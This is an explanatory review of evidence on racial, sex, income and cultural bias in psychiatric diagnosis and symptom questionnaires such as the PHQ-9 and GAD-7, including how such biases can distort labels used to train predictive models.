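Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018), in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, pooled 55 US studies and found an odds ratio of 2.42 (95% interval 1.59 to 3.66) for Black patients compared with white patients. If 5 of every 100 white patients at a clinic have the diagnosis, this ratio means that about 11 of every 100 Black patients do.

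They also asked whether structured interviews shrink the gap. The odds ratio was 2.43 in the 41 studies with unstructured assessments and 1.77 in the 14 studies with structured interviews. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that the interviews make no difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the unstructured odds ratio could be from 0.8 to 2.3 times the structured one, so structured interviews might do nothing or might remove most of the gap. The two sets of studies also covered different patients, so something other than the interview could explain the lower figure. The evidence is clearer that some gap remains with structured interviews, since the low end of their interval is 1.31.

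*Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* (Van der Ven, Olino and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar average odds ratio, 2.07 (1.64 to 2.61), from 19 estimates. The ratio was 2.22 among inpatients and 1.86 in outpatient and mixed settings. The individual estimates range from slightly below 1 to about 5, and chance explains almost none of that spread, so the average is a fair summary of the literature but a poor guide to any particular hospital. The pooled figures are unadjusted, so they include any effect of age, income or neighborhood.

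The gap in England is wider. *Ethnic inequalities in the incidence of diagnosis of severe mental illness* (Halvorsrud, Nazroo and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of how often people in a population were first diagnosed over a given period. Black African people had 5.72 times the majority population's risk of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and Black Caribbean people had 5.20 times the risk. The risk was more than twice as high for South Asian people and for white people from minority backgrounds, such as Irish or Polish immigrants.

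### Evidence that more people are ill

In England, Halvorsrud and colleagues found that Black African people had 4.07 times the majority population's risk of being diagnosed with a mood disorder with psychosis, and Black Caribbean people had 2.91 times the risk. If clinicians were simply recording Black patients' mood disorders as schizophrenia, both groups should have a lower risk of these diagnoses than the majority.

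Confusing the two illnesses moves patients from one category to the other but leaves the total unchanged. Black Caribbean people have 5.20 times the majority's rate of one diagnosis and 2.91 times its rate of the other, so their combined rate must be between three and five times as high, which swapped diagnoses cannot explain. Clinicians could still be diagnosing psychosis in Black people who have neither illness. Halvorsrud and colleagues add that people living in the Caribbean do not have these high rates. The cause is therefore unlikely to be inherited, and is probably how Black people live in England or how English clinicians diagnose them.

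Surveys of the general public avoid the clinician's judgment altogether. Van der Ven and colleagues pooled studies of psychotic symptoms and experiences, such as hearing a voice that nobody else hears, which many people report without having a psychotic disorder. In national surveys of 16,423 Americans, 15.3% of Black, 13.6% of Latino, 9.7% of white and 9.6% of Asian respondents reported such experiences. Across 15 estimates, Black people scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than white people. (The paper's abstract gives 0.10, but its detailed results list that figure for the comparison between Black and Asian people.)

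This small difference in the average could mean a large difference at the extreme. Suppose the tendency to psychosis follows a bell curve and 1% of white people are past the point where it becomes schizophrenia. If the curve for Black people is 0.23 standard deviations higher, 1.8% of them are past the same point. On these assumptions, a real difference in illness could account for most of a twofold gap.

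The calculation works only if the surveys measure the same tendency that leads to schizophrenia, and they may not. Latino Americans also reported more psychotic experiences than white Americans, but their odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were not clearly higher (odds ratio 1.12, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.69). The questions may also mean different things to different people. For example, someone the police often stop may be right to say that others are watching them. On one screening questionnaire, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis scored as high as people who were, or higher. This suggests the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same level of a condition have the same expected score whatever their group.

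Van der Ven and colleagues give plausible causes for a real excess, including discrimination, trauma, poor neighborhoods and complications around birth. They also cite a study that followed the children of women in prenatal care. Black children in the study were more than twice as likely as white children to receive a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis (schizophrenia or a related disorder in which the psychosis is not part of a mood disorder) in their lifetime. Because the study followed people from birth, its sample wasn't limited to those who reached a hospital, but it still relied on clinicians' diagnoses.

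### Diagnosis with the patient's race concealed

Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003), in *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, tested for misdiagnosis in 195 Black and white patients at a Cincinnati hospital. All had at least one psychotic symptom on admission, and each received three diagnoses:

- The patient's hospital psychiatrist made a diagnosis in the usual way.
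- A trained interviewer made one with a standard structured interview.
- Two outside psychiatrists agreed on one after reading the interview transcript and hospital records. Two editors, one Black and one white, had first removed every reference to race and rewritten the language to sound like a Midwestern newscaster.

The outside psychiatrists did no better than chance when asked to guess which patients were Black. They diagnosed a mood disorder in 79 of the 195 patients. The table shows how many of these 79 were diagnosed differently by the people who had met them.

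| Patients with a mood disorder, according to the outside psychiatrists | Number | Schizophrenia spectrum, hospital | Schizophrenia spectrum or schizoaffective, hospital | Schizophrenia spectrum, interviewer | Schizophrenia spectrum or schizoaffective, interviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black men | 17 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Black women | 22 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| White men | 25 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
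| White women | 15 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Hospital psychiatrists diagnosed a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder in 24% of the Black men and 5% of the other patients. The difference remained after adjustment for age, education, income, parents' jobs and drug use. Black women were no more likely than white patients to receive the diagnosis.

The interviewers' results are more surprising. Strakowski's team had earlier found that clinicians recorded mood symptoms less often in Black patients, which suggested that clinicians should ask more thorough questions. But the gap remained even though the structured interview requires the interviewer to ask about every symptom. The interviewers did not rate the severity of Black men's mania, depression or psychosis as significantly different from other patients', but they disagreed with the outside psychiatrists about timing. They judged that 47% of the Black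 men had had psychotic symptoms without significant mood symptoms, compared with 15% in the outside psychiatrists' ratings, and that only 24% had had periods of recovery, compared with 59%. Psychiatrists use these judgments to distinguish schizophrenia from a mood disorder. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and call it preliminary.

Seventeen men is a small group. The interviewers also knew the hospital's working diagnosis, so they may have picked up some of its errors instead of making the same ones independently.

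Strakowski and colleagues think it unlikely that the outside psychiatrists were the ones who were wrong, even though they never saw the patients. The interviewers, who described each patient's behavior for the transcript, did not always identify schizophrenia in the same Black men as the hospital psychiatrists did. If the transcripts had lacked some visible sign of schizophrenia, the interviewers and hospital psychiatrists should have noticed it in the same men. But the comparison covers only patients who had a mood disorder according to the outside psychiatrists, so it can reveal mood disorders misdiagnosed as schizophrenia but not the reverse. It also cannot show whether schizophrenia is equally common in Black and white patients.

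Gara, Vega and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment*, used the same method with 610 Black, white and Latino patients at six medical centers. Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012) reports that all the patients had significant mood symptoms and that editors removed names, places and any phrasing that might reveal ethnicity. Clinicians who knew the patients' race were more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients than in white patients, with an odds ratio of 2.7 (1.5 to 5.1) after adjusting for whether experts who did not know the patient's race had diagnosed a serious mood disorder. The study found no such difference between Latino and white patients.

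The symptom ratings make this harder to interpret. Black and white patients had equally severe depression and mania, but Black patients had more severe hallucinations and delusions, even when rated by experts who did not know their race. The study lists adjustments for mood disorder, age, sex, income, education and site, but not for the severity of psychosis. Some clinicians may therefore have been responding to a real difference between patients. The researchers think clinicians give psychotic symptoms too much weight in Black patients. The Cincinnati study supports this view, because the gap remained there even though symptoms were about equally severe. The DSM also supports it, because it requires clinicians to rule out a mood disorder before diagnosing schizophrenia, however severe the hallucinations are.

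Another reason Gara and colleagues suspected misdiagnosis is that population surveys do not show the high rates that clinics record. But Whaley and Geller (2003) warn that household surveys include too few Black men and may therefore underestimate illness in minority groups. Such surveys miss people who are homeless, in prison or in the hospital.

### Depression and mania that clinicians may overlook

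Another way to look for misdiagnosis is to check whether patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis are depressed. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) did this with the records of 1,657 Black and white outpatients in New Jersey, where clinicians had to screen every new patient for depression. Among patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis, 8 of 43 Black patients and 2 of 80 white patients had scores that indicated moderately severe or severe depression. With only ten such patients in total, the adjusted odds ratio of 8.2 is imprecise. Its published confidence interval is 2.68 to 25.03, but the paper's test statistic implies a wider one, from about 1.7 to 40.

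Some of the eight Black patients may have had a mood disorder that clinicians overlooked. Others may have had both schizophrenia and depression, and the records do not show which symptoms came first. Only about half to two-thirds of people with such high scores have major depression.

The clinics also did not have the disparity that the study set out to explain. By the paper's counts, 7.2% of Black patients and 7.6% of white patients had a schizophrenia diagnosis. If the eight depressed Black patients were misdiagnosed, errors fell mainly on one group even though the overall rates were similar. A developer who only compared the two groups' diagnosis rates would find nothing wrong.

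Bipolar disorder may also look different in Black patients. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* (Li, Richards and Goes, 2023) compared the symptoms of 4,423 people with bipolar I disorder, the form that involves full mania. Black patients had 2.45 times the odds of persecutory hallucinations and 0.44 times the odds of reporting an abnormally elevated mood, the textbook sign of mania. Even without prejudice, a clinician who looked for the textbook signs in everyone would miss the illness more often in Black patients. That would still be assessment bias, because the error depends on the patient's group.

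The interviewers in that study knew each patient's race, so they may have rated similar answers differently. Li and colleagues point out that symptoms such as insomnia, which were also more common in Black patients, leave less room for interpretation. They also found that about 12% of the Black patients were taking lithium, compared with 24% of the white patients, although all of them met the study's criteria for bipolar disorder.

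Clinicians may also misread emotion. In *The weaponization of medicine*, Faber, Khanna Roy and colleagues (2023) suggest that clinicians who feel less empathy for Black patients mistake their sadness for anger and their fear for paranoia. They also argue that the stress of racism makes more Black people ill, so they accept both explanations of the gap. The experiments they cite measured how people react to seeing others in pain and did not test how clinicians diagnose, so the link to schizophrenia is unproven. A planned student project, the Laidlaw Scholars Network's *The Impact of Race and Gender on Psychiatric Diagnosis and Treatment Equity*, would test a similar idea by showing clinicians videos and asking whether they treat a patient's reasonable mistrust as a symptom.

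### A disorder that a standard interview missed

Errors can also leave people without a diagnosis. Chasson, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Missed diagnoses in African Americans with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, studied 74 Black adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts or feel driven to repeat actions such as checking or washing. The researchers established who had OCD using all their evidence, including several interviews and questionnaires. The OCD section of the standard structured interview alone would have identified 49 of the 74, a sensitivity of 66%.

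Poor training is an unlikely cause. The interviewers had practiced under supervision, and Black interviewers were used whenever possible. Most of the 25 missed patients had also disclosed symptoms, with 84% saying yes to the opening question about obsessions and 80% to the one about compulsions. They failed to qualify on the more detailed questions that followed. On average, their symptoms were milder than those of the patients the interview identified.

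Chasson and colleagues had no white comparison group, so the interview might miss a third of white people with OCD too. Their sample also included some people whose symptoms had fallen below the threshold for diagnosis, which makes some of the misses less surprising. If the interview does miss OCD more often in Black people than in white people, training data from structured interviews could contain too many diagnoses of schizophrenia in Black patients and too few of OCD.

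### Identical cases and the patient's sex

In a vignette experiment, clinicians diagnose the same written or acted case while the researchers change only the patient's sex or race. Marti Loring and Brian Powell published the best-known example, *Gender, Race, and DSM-III*, in 1988. They gave 290 psychiatrists two case histories. Although the cases clearly fitted the DSM-III criteria, the sex and race of both the patient and the psychiatrist influenced the diagnosis.

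A later experiment with a similar design did not find the same pattern. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2002 annual meeting, 321 psychiatrists each watched one of four videos of an elderly patient with depression, who was a Black man, a white man, a Black woman or a white woman. Major depression was diagnosed by 88% of the psychiatrists who saw the Black man, 83% for the white man, 80% for the Black woman and 73% for the white woman. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. A further analysis found that the men had 1.8 times the women's odds of a depression diagnosis, but the confidence interval started at 1.03, so this could easily be a chance result.

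The two experiments used different illnesses and different samples, so the second is not a strict replication. Psychiatrists who volunteer for a study at a conference may be more careful than most. Still, the second experiment is good evidence that race alone does not lead psychiatrists to overlook a clear case of depression. The patients in Cincinnati were harder to diagnose because they had both mood and psychotic symptoms and the psychiatrist had to decide which mattered more.

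*Sex bias in the diagnosis of histrionic and antisocial personality disorders* varied the ambiguity of the cases as well as the patient's sex. Histrionic personality disorder involves dramatic, attention-seeking behavior, and antisocial personality disorder involves disregard for other people's rights. Some of the 354 psychologists diagnosed whole case histories, while others judged whether single features of those histories met the diagnostic criteria. The patient's sex affected the diagnoses but not the judgments of single features. Similarly, the Cincinnati interviewers rated Black men's symptoms about as severe as other patients' but combined them into a different diagnosis.

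Clinicians may diagnose the same symptoms differently partly because they rely on what they know about who usually has a disorder. Kolker (1994) examined this explanation in *An Investigation of Diagnostic Sex Bias for Narcissistic Personality Disorder*. Clinicians tended to over-diagnose the disorder in men and under-diagnose it in women, and the DSM itself gave information about how common such disorders were in each sex. Using that information is sensible when the symptoms fit two disorders equally well, and it can reduce the total number of errors. But the remaining errors then fall mostly on unusual patients, such as women with a disorder more common in men. If the figures come from past diagnoses, earlier mistakes also help to justify new ones.

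Clinicians may diagnose autism less often in women than in men with the same symptoms. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Rachel Loomes, Laura Hull and William Mandy found about 4.6 males for every female in studies that counted existing diagnoses, but only 3.3 in studies that actively looked for autism in the general population. If clinicians recognized autism equally well in both sexes, the two ratios should be about the same. The remaining difference between the sexes may be real, or the assessments may still miss some girls because researchers developed them mostly with boys. Girls whose autism is missed may be diagnosed only as adults, after years of treatment for anxiety or depression.

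### How much of the gap is bias?

No study has measured how much of the racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses comes from misdiagnosis and how much from illness, but the error rates from Cincinnati allow an estimate of how much misdiagnosis could explain. Suppose a hospital admits 100 Black men and 100 other patients with psychosis, and in each group 60 have schizophrenia and 40 have a mood disorder, which is close to the mix in the study. If psychiatrists wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in 24% of the Black men with a mood disorder and 5% of the other patients with one, they will record it in about 70 Black men and 62 others, an odds ratio of 1.4.

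If only 20 in each group had schizophrenia and 80 had a mood disorder, the same error rates would produce about 39 schizophrenia diagnoses among the Black men and 24 among the others, an odds ratio of 2.0. The same tendency to misdiagnose would therefore explain less than half of the average American gap at one hospital and nearly all of it at another. These figures are rough because the 24% comes from only 17 men and the calculation leaves out people with schizophrenia who receive the wrong diagnosis.

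Assessment bias very probably explains part of the gap in schizophrenia diagnoses between Black and white American men who have both psychotic and mood symptoms. The evidence is weaker for Black women, who showed no excess of schizophrenia diagnoses in Cincinnati. In England, some of the excess among Black patients is probably real, because confusion between schizophrenia and mood disorders cannot explain higher rates of both. A developer who lowered the rate of schizophrenia diagnoses in Black patients' records to match the white rate would therefore remove correct diagnoses along with wrong ones.

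## Do symptom questionnaires measure the same thing across income groups and cultures?

Symptom questionnaires leave out the clinician's judgment, but their results still depend on how patients understand the questions and why they have the symptoms. Large studies have found that the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, works similarly across income groups, levels of education and many ethnic groups. The evidence is more mixed for the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety. But these studies compare whole groups, and a questionnaire that is fair on average can still give misleading scores for people whose circumstances affect their sleep, energy or meals.

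### When two groups' scores are comparable

Researchers infer a person's level of depression from the answers to several questions. In the usual model, the score on one question is:

item score = intercept + loading × level of the condition + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose level is zero. The loading is how much the expected score rises with each one-unit increase in level. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a week of noisy neighbors.

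Measurement invariance requires each question to have the same intercept and loading in every group. The table shows expected scores on an invented question about sleep. Group B has a higher intercept than group A, and group C has a lower loading.

| Level of depression | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (none) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 (moderate) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 (severe) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

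People in group B score half a point more on the question than equally depressed people in group A, so group B looks more depressed than it is. In group C, healthy people score the same as in group A, but severely depressed people score a point less, so the question understates depression most in the people who are most ill. Both are examples of differential item functioning, in which people with the same level of a condition answer a question differently depending on their group.

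Researchers test for invariance in four steps, which Villarreal-Zegarra, Copez-Lonzoy and colleagues (2019) describe in *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in each group. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, strong or scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and strict invariance adds equal amounts of error. Comparing average scores requires at least scalar invariance. At each step, researchers force the values to be equal across groups and check how much worse the model fits the data. They often use the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, and accept a change of less than 0.01.

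The test compares the questions with one another, so it can detect when a group scores high on sleep but not on the other symptoms. But if people in one group play down all their symptoms to a similar degree, their answers look like those of a less depressed group, and no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish the two.

### Night shifts, missed meals and the PHQ-9

People completing the PHQ-9 rate how often each of the nine DSM symptoms of depression has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023) report in *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* that this cutoff had a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 12% in the original research with 6,000 patients.

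Suppose two people are equally depressed, but one works days and has enough to eat, while the other works nights and runs short of food before payday. The night work and lack of food add one point each for sleep, tiredness and appetite to the second person's questionnaire score.

| Symptom | Day worker | Night worker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little interest or pleasure | 1 | 1 |
| Low mood | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 1 | 2 |
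| Tiredness | 1 | 2 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 0 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 1 | 1 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 1 | 1 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

Only the night worker screens positive. Neither person has misread a question, because the PHQ-9 records how often a symptom occurs, not what causes it. In the model, the intercepts for three questions are one point higher for people in the night worker's situation.

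A study that compares income groups could easily miss this. If one in ten low-income respondents were in the night worker's situation and scored three extra points, the group's average total would rise by only 0.3 points. The questionnaire would probably pass the test, even though the extra points could decide the result for each of those people.

### Tests across income, education and ethnicity

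The most direct evidence on economic status comes from a national survey of 30,449 adults in Peru, whom Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues divided into three groups by household possessions. The PHQ-9 met the strict standard across these groups, and also across education levels, sexes, and urban and rural areas. The questionnaire is therefore unlikely to badly mismeasure depression among poorer Peruvians as a group, though possessions are only a rough guide to who works nights or goes hungry.

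Whether a questionnaire is judged to measure the same thing across groups also depends on how much change in model fit researchers allow. *Measurement invariance of the GAD-5 Generalized Anxiety Disorder Scale* tested a five-question anxiety scale on 79,473 people in Mexico and allowed the fit index to change by no more than 0.002. By that standard, the loadings were equal across sex, age and education, but the intercepts were not. In Peru, the index fell by 0.007 when researchers constrained the intercepts to be equal across economic groups, which is within the usual limit but above the one used in Mexico.

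Two American studies support using the PHQ-9 across racial and ethnic groups. Patel, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire‐9 (PHQ‐9) depression screener*, found that it measured depression the same way across sex, race or ethnicity, and education in survey data from 31,366 people. *Assessing the differential item functioning of PHQ-9 items* (2023) used the records of 14,000 patients from eight health systems, with equal numbers from seven racial and ethnic groups. Every question functioned differently between groups, and the differences were statistically significant but too small to matter clinically. Broad categories such as "Asian" could still hide differences between, say, Korean and Filipino patients.

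*Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) compared 23,182 Amsterdam residents from six groups (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, Ghanaian and two Surinamese) to test whether differences in how people answer could explain why minorities report more depression. The PHQ-9 again met the strict standard. The table adds up the study's two highest answer categories and shows why differences in a few bodily symptoms are not enough to explain the gap.

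| Symptom on more than half of days | Dutch | Moroccan | Turkish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiredness | 13.4% | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Sleep problems | 13.9% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 5.8% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| Low mood | 3.6% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Feeling like a failure | 4.3% | 9.6% | 11.6% |

Low mood was more than four times as common among Turkish residents as among Dutch residents, a larger ratio than for any of the bodily symptoms. If long shifts or poor meals raised only the scores for tiredness, sleep and appetite, the groups should have reported similar rates of low mood.

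The study provides less evidence about severe depression. Few people chose the highest answers on some questions, so Galenkamp and colleagues merged "more than half of the days" with "nearly every day" for low mood and several other symptoms. This would have hidden any group difference in how people choose between those two answers. Only 28% of the people invited took part, and those with severe symptoms may have been less likely to do so.

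Some studies find individual questions that work differently across groups. In a Korean survey of 5,347 adults, Lee and colleagues found that the intercept for sleep problems differed between men and women, and that the loading for suicidal thoughts differed by education. They still concluded that the scale as a whole allows comparisons. *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?* cites earlier research in which Turkish immigrants and Germans differed on sleep, appetite and loss of interest. Two of these are among the symptoms that separated the day worker from the night worker, so developers have some reason to check those two even when the total score is comparable across groups.

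### Anxiety scores are less consistent

*Anxiety and depression screening across diverse populations* (2025) matched 4,669 Black and 4,669 white American college students. The PHQ-9 was invariant between Black and white students of the same sex, meaning it measured depression in the same way in both groups. The GAD-7 was invariant between Black and white men, but for women only the loadings were equal, meaning each item was as strongly related to anxiety in both groups. Black women are likely to score lower than equally anxious white women, so a single cutoff would miss more anxious Black women. An earlier study by Parkerson and others, cited in *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, also found that Black Americans with high levels of anxiety symptoms scored lower than other participants.

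The student study also found that men often score lower on both questionnaires than equally depressed or anxious women. Other studies have had mixed results on sex differences. *Sex Differences in Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* found that the GAD-7 had equal loadings but unequal intercepts for men and women among 1,966 South African students. *Factor structure, measurement invariance, and concurrent validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* found equal intercepts for men and women at a Norwegian psychiatric clinic.

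In India, by contrast, *Are the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 Suitable for Use in India?* found equal GAD-7 intercepts in every comparison. Less educated people had more severe symptoms on both questionnaires, and the gap was larger in estimates of the underlying level than in simple totals of the answers. Simple totals can therefore understate a real difference as well as exaggerate one.

### Hardship can also make people ill

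Subtracting points from poor people's scores to account for cases like the night worker's would be a mistake if poverty causes depression, and there is good evidence that it contributes. *Financial stress and depression in adults*, a systematic review, includes four studies from rich countries that linked financial hardship to depression even after adjusting for other characteristics. In one American study, depression increased after hardship. An Australian study initially found only a weak link over time, but its results agreed with the American ones when reanalyzed in the same way. Current hardship was more strongly linked to depression than past hardship.

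Surveys that use symptom scores can't easily separate illness from circumstances. At a university in the southeastern United States, *Food Insecurity, Depression, and Race* found moderate to severe PHQ-9 scores in 30.0% of students who lacked reliable access to food, compared with 12.3% of other students. Hunger and depression may each have led to the other, but missed meals may also have added points for appetite and tiredness in students who weren't depressed. *Sleep disturbance-related depressive symptom and brain volume reduction in shift-working nurses* found at least mild depression scores in 39% of nurses who worked shifts and in none who worked only days. With just 33 nurses, the study could not establish how much of this difference was due to illness rather than lost sleep.

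The GAD-7 offers a partial check because it has no questions about sleep, appetite or tiredness. *Assessing anxiety in high-altitude Tibetan communities* found that people in households earning less than 3,000 yuan a month scored 3.12 points higher than those in households earning more than 10,000. Hunger and night work could not have produced that gap by adding points for bodily symptoms. But the scale does include a question about worrying too much, and people who can't pay the rent may score higher on it because they have good reason to worry.

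Suppose 100 night workers score between 10 and 12 on the PHQ-9, and a careful interview would find depression in 40 of them. If the clinic overcorrected by subtracting three points from each score, all 100 would fall below the cutoff. The clinic would avoid 60 false alarms but miss all 40 people with depression.

The DSM criteria do not exclude symptoms caused by debt or insecure work. To identify such causes, a clinician has to ask further questions, such as whether the patient sleeps well on nights off, or whether they are eating less because they have no appetite or because there is too little food in the house. A questionnaire's total score contains none of this information, so a model trained on the total cannot recover it.

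### Distress expressed through the body

People also differ in which symptoms they mention. Galenkamp and colleagues give the example of Chinese patients who report boredom, pain or fatigue when a Western clinician might expect sadness. Anthropologists use the term "idiom of distress" for a culture's shared way of expressing suffering, which may involve the body, the emotions or both.

The best-studied example is neurasthenia, or *shenjing shuairuo* ("weakness of the nerves"), once a very common diagnosis in China. Patients typically complained of headaches, poor sleep, dizziness and exhaustion. In 1982, the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman reported on 100 patients with the diagnosis at a clinic in Hunan. When he interviewed them, 87 met American criteria for major depression.

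These patients may have had depression and described it in bodily terms. Or they may have had a different illness that also fit the American criteria for depression, which include poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating. Kleinman himself warned against assuming that a diagnosis developed in one culture is valid in another just because patients there meet its criteria.

How researchers ask about symptoms may affect the answers as much as culture does. In 2008, the psychologist Andrew Ryder and colleagues compared Chinese and Canadian psychiatric outpatients. The Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms when they described their problems freely and in a structured interview, but not on a questionnaire. The Canadians reported more psychological symptoms with all three methods. A form that asks everyone about mood may therefore pick up symptoms that some patients would not volunteer.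 Galenkamp and colleagues cite research suggesting that people all over the world express distress through bodily symptoms, not mainly people outside the West.

The PHQ-9 has no question about headaches, pain or dizziness. If those are a group's main signs of depression, its members may score too low, and testing the nine existing questions won't necessarily reveal what is missing. Researchers need to interview people before they settle on the questions. *Predicting the impacts of land management for sustainable development on depression risk* removed the question about suicidal thoughts in Uganda because people seemed to misinterpret it in a pilot. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* adapted an eight-question version to local culture in Madagascar and found it invariant across ethnic groups and levels of education. Such work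 also has to account for translation and dialect, which can change a question's meaning.

### Maltreatment scores and the prediction of illness

A questionnaire can measure something equally well in two groups and still predict illness better in one of them. Schools and clinics increasingly ask young people about abuse, neglect and other adverse experiences to find those at risk of mental illness. *Psychometric evaluation of an Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACEs) measurement tool* found that one scale of these experiences had equal loadings and intercepts across race, sex and socioeconomic status in 97,314 American adults. Yet *Debate*, a paper on the harms and benefits of this screening, cites research in which the usual cutoffs produced disproportionately many false positives among Black boys and false negatives among Hispanic girls. Both results can be right, because the effect of the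 same amount of abuse on a child's mental health may depend on the child's other risks and sources of support.

Choi and Cohen (2025), in *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health*, examined how well mental health problems could be predicted in 839 American adolescents, many of whom had come to the attention of child protection services. At age 12, the children reported how often they had experienced physical, emotional and sexual abuse and neglect. They also completed a symptom checklist, on which a high score for depression, anxiety, anger, post-traumatic stress or dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or the world) counted as a mental health problem.

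The researchers measured accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen child with a problem has a higher maltreatment score than a randomly chosen child without one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For problems at age 12, the AUC was 0.84 in white children (95% interval 0.74 to 0.95) and 0.67 in Black children (0.54 to 0.80), a statistically significant difference.

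Only 11 white and 20 Black children had a problem at that age, so moving the score of one of those white children from the bottom of the range to the top could change the white AUC by up to 0.09. Choi and Cohen treat any comparison involving fewer than 20 cases as exploratory. Calibration also differed by race. They had predicted that high scores would overstate the risk for Black adolescents, but the clearest racial error was that the model underestimated the risk for white adolescents.

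The gap did not persist when the same scores were used to predict problems at age 16. The AUC was 0.65 for Black adolescents and 0.63 for white ones. This difference was not significant, but 18 and 13 cases are too few to rule out a sizable one. For age 18, no maltreatment measure reached the study's minimum AUC of 0.64 in the full sample, so the researchers did not compare groups. A tool that identifies current distress better in white children may therefore not predict later distress any better in them.

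Choi and Cohen recommend focusing on emotional abuse, which they consider fairer because it showed no statistically significant racial difference. However, the sample was probably too small for the test to detect the difference. At age 12, the AUC for the frequency of emotional abuse was 0.85 in white children and 0.67 in Black children, almost the same gap as for all maltreatment combined.

The study can't show why accuracy differed at age 12. The researchers suggest that religious communities and other support may protect some Black adolescents from the effects of maltreatment, which would be a real difference in how maltreatment affects children. But the gap could also come from measurement error, if the symptom checklist measures distress less accurately in one group or if some children are less willing to disclose both abuse and symptoms.

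### Using questionnaire scores as training labels

Developers often use questionnaire scores as labels because they are cheap to collect and look more objective than a clinician's diagnosis. *Structural determinants of depressive symptoms among refugees and host communities*, a machine-learning study in South Sudan, used the PHQ-9 total as the outcome, with poverty and food insecurity among the features. If lack of food raises scores on the appetite, sleep and tiredness items, a model in such a study can predict those extra points without detecting any more depression. Food insecurity would then look like a stronger cause of depression than it is.

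The same thing can happen when nobody mentions income. Suppose a developer trains a phone app to predict PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more. The night worker is labeled as depressed and the day worker is not, so the app can learn to treat phone use at 3 a.m. as a sign of depression. If the developer tests the app against more PHQ-9 scores, it will appear accurate, because the test labels contain the same extra points. With the GAD-7, the error could be in the opposite direction, and a model could learn to miss anxiety in some Black women. Both errors would be label bias, even though no clinician made a prejudiced judgment.

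Developers can check for the problem if they keep all nine answers instead of only the total. They can then train a second model on a total that leaves out sleep, tiredness and appetite, and see whether income or night-time activity becomes much less important. *Food Insecurity and Mental Health* dropped the sleep question for a related reason, because it overlapped with a separate measure of sleep problems. But a large change would not prove that the original labels were wrong, since poor sleep and exhaustion are also real symptoms of depression. Checking the labels would require structured interviews with a sample from each group, including people with low scores, because interviews with high scorers alone would reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

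## How do language and dialect change the symptoms that are measured?

Patients use language to describe their symptoms, and clinicians treat the way patients speak as a sign of illness. A second language or an unfamiliar dialect can affect both. *Rethinking language, cognition and assessment in psychosis* gives the example of a patient who says little and takes a long time to answer. This could point to depression, schizophrenia, dementia or a refusal to cooperate, but the patient may just be searching for words in a second language. Software that scores speech has the same problem, and there is now better evidence of errors in this software than in bilingual interviews.

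### Interviews in a first or second language

In 1973, the psychiatrist Luis Marcos and colleagues reported on ten Spanish-speaking patients with schizophrenia who each had one interview in Spanish and one in English. Psychiatrists rated them as more severely ill in the English interviews. But other clinicians, including Del Castillo, described patients who reported more severe psychotic symptoms in their mother tongue than in a second language.

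*Assessment of Psychiatric Symptomatology in Bilingual Psychotic Patients* (Erkoreka, Ozamiz-Etxebarria and colleagues, 2020) pooled the 1973 study with three others that all found more severe symptoms in the mother tongue, for a total of 283 patients. A fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the studies measured the same effect, puts ratings 0.44 standard deviations higher in the mother tongue. A random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary between studies, gives 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.03. (The paper's abstract attributes the 0.44 to the random-effects model, but its results section does not.) The studies' results differ far more than chance would explain, so the random-effects estimate is safer, and it is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

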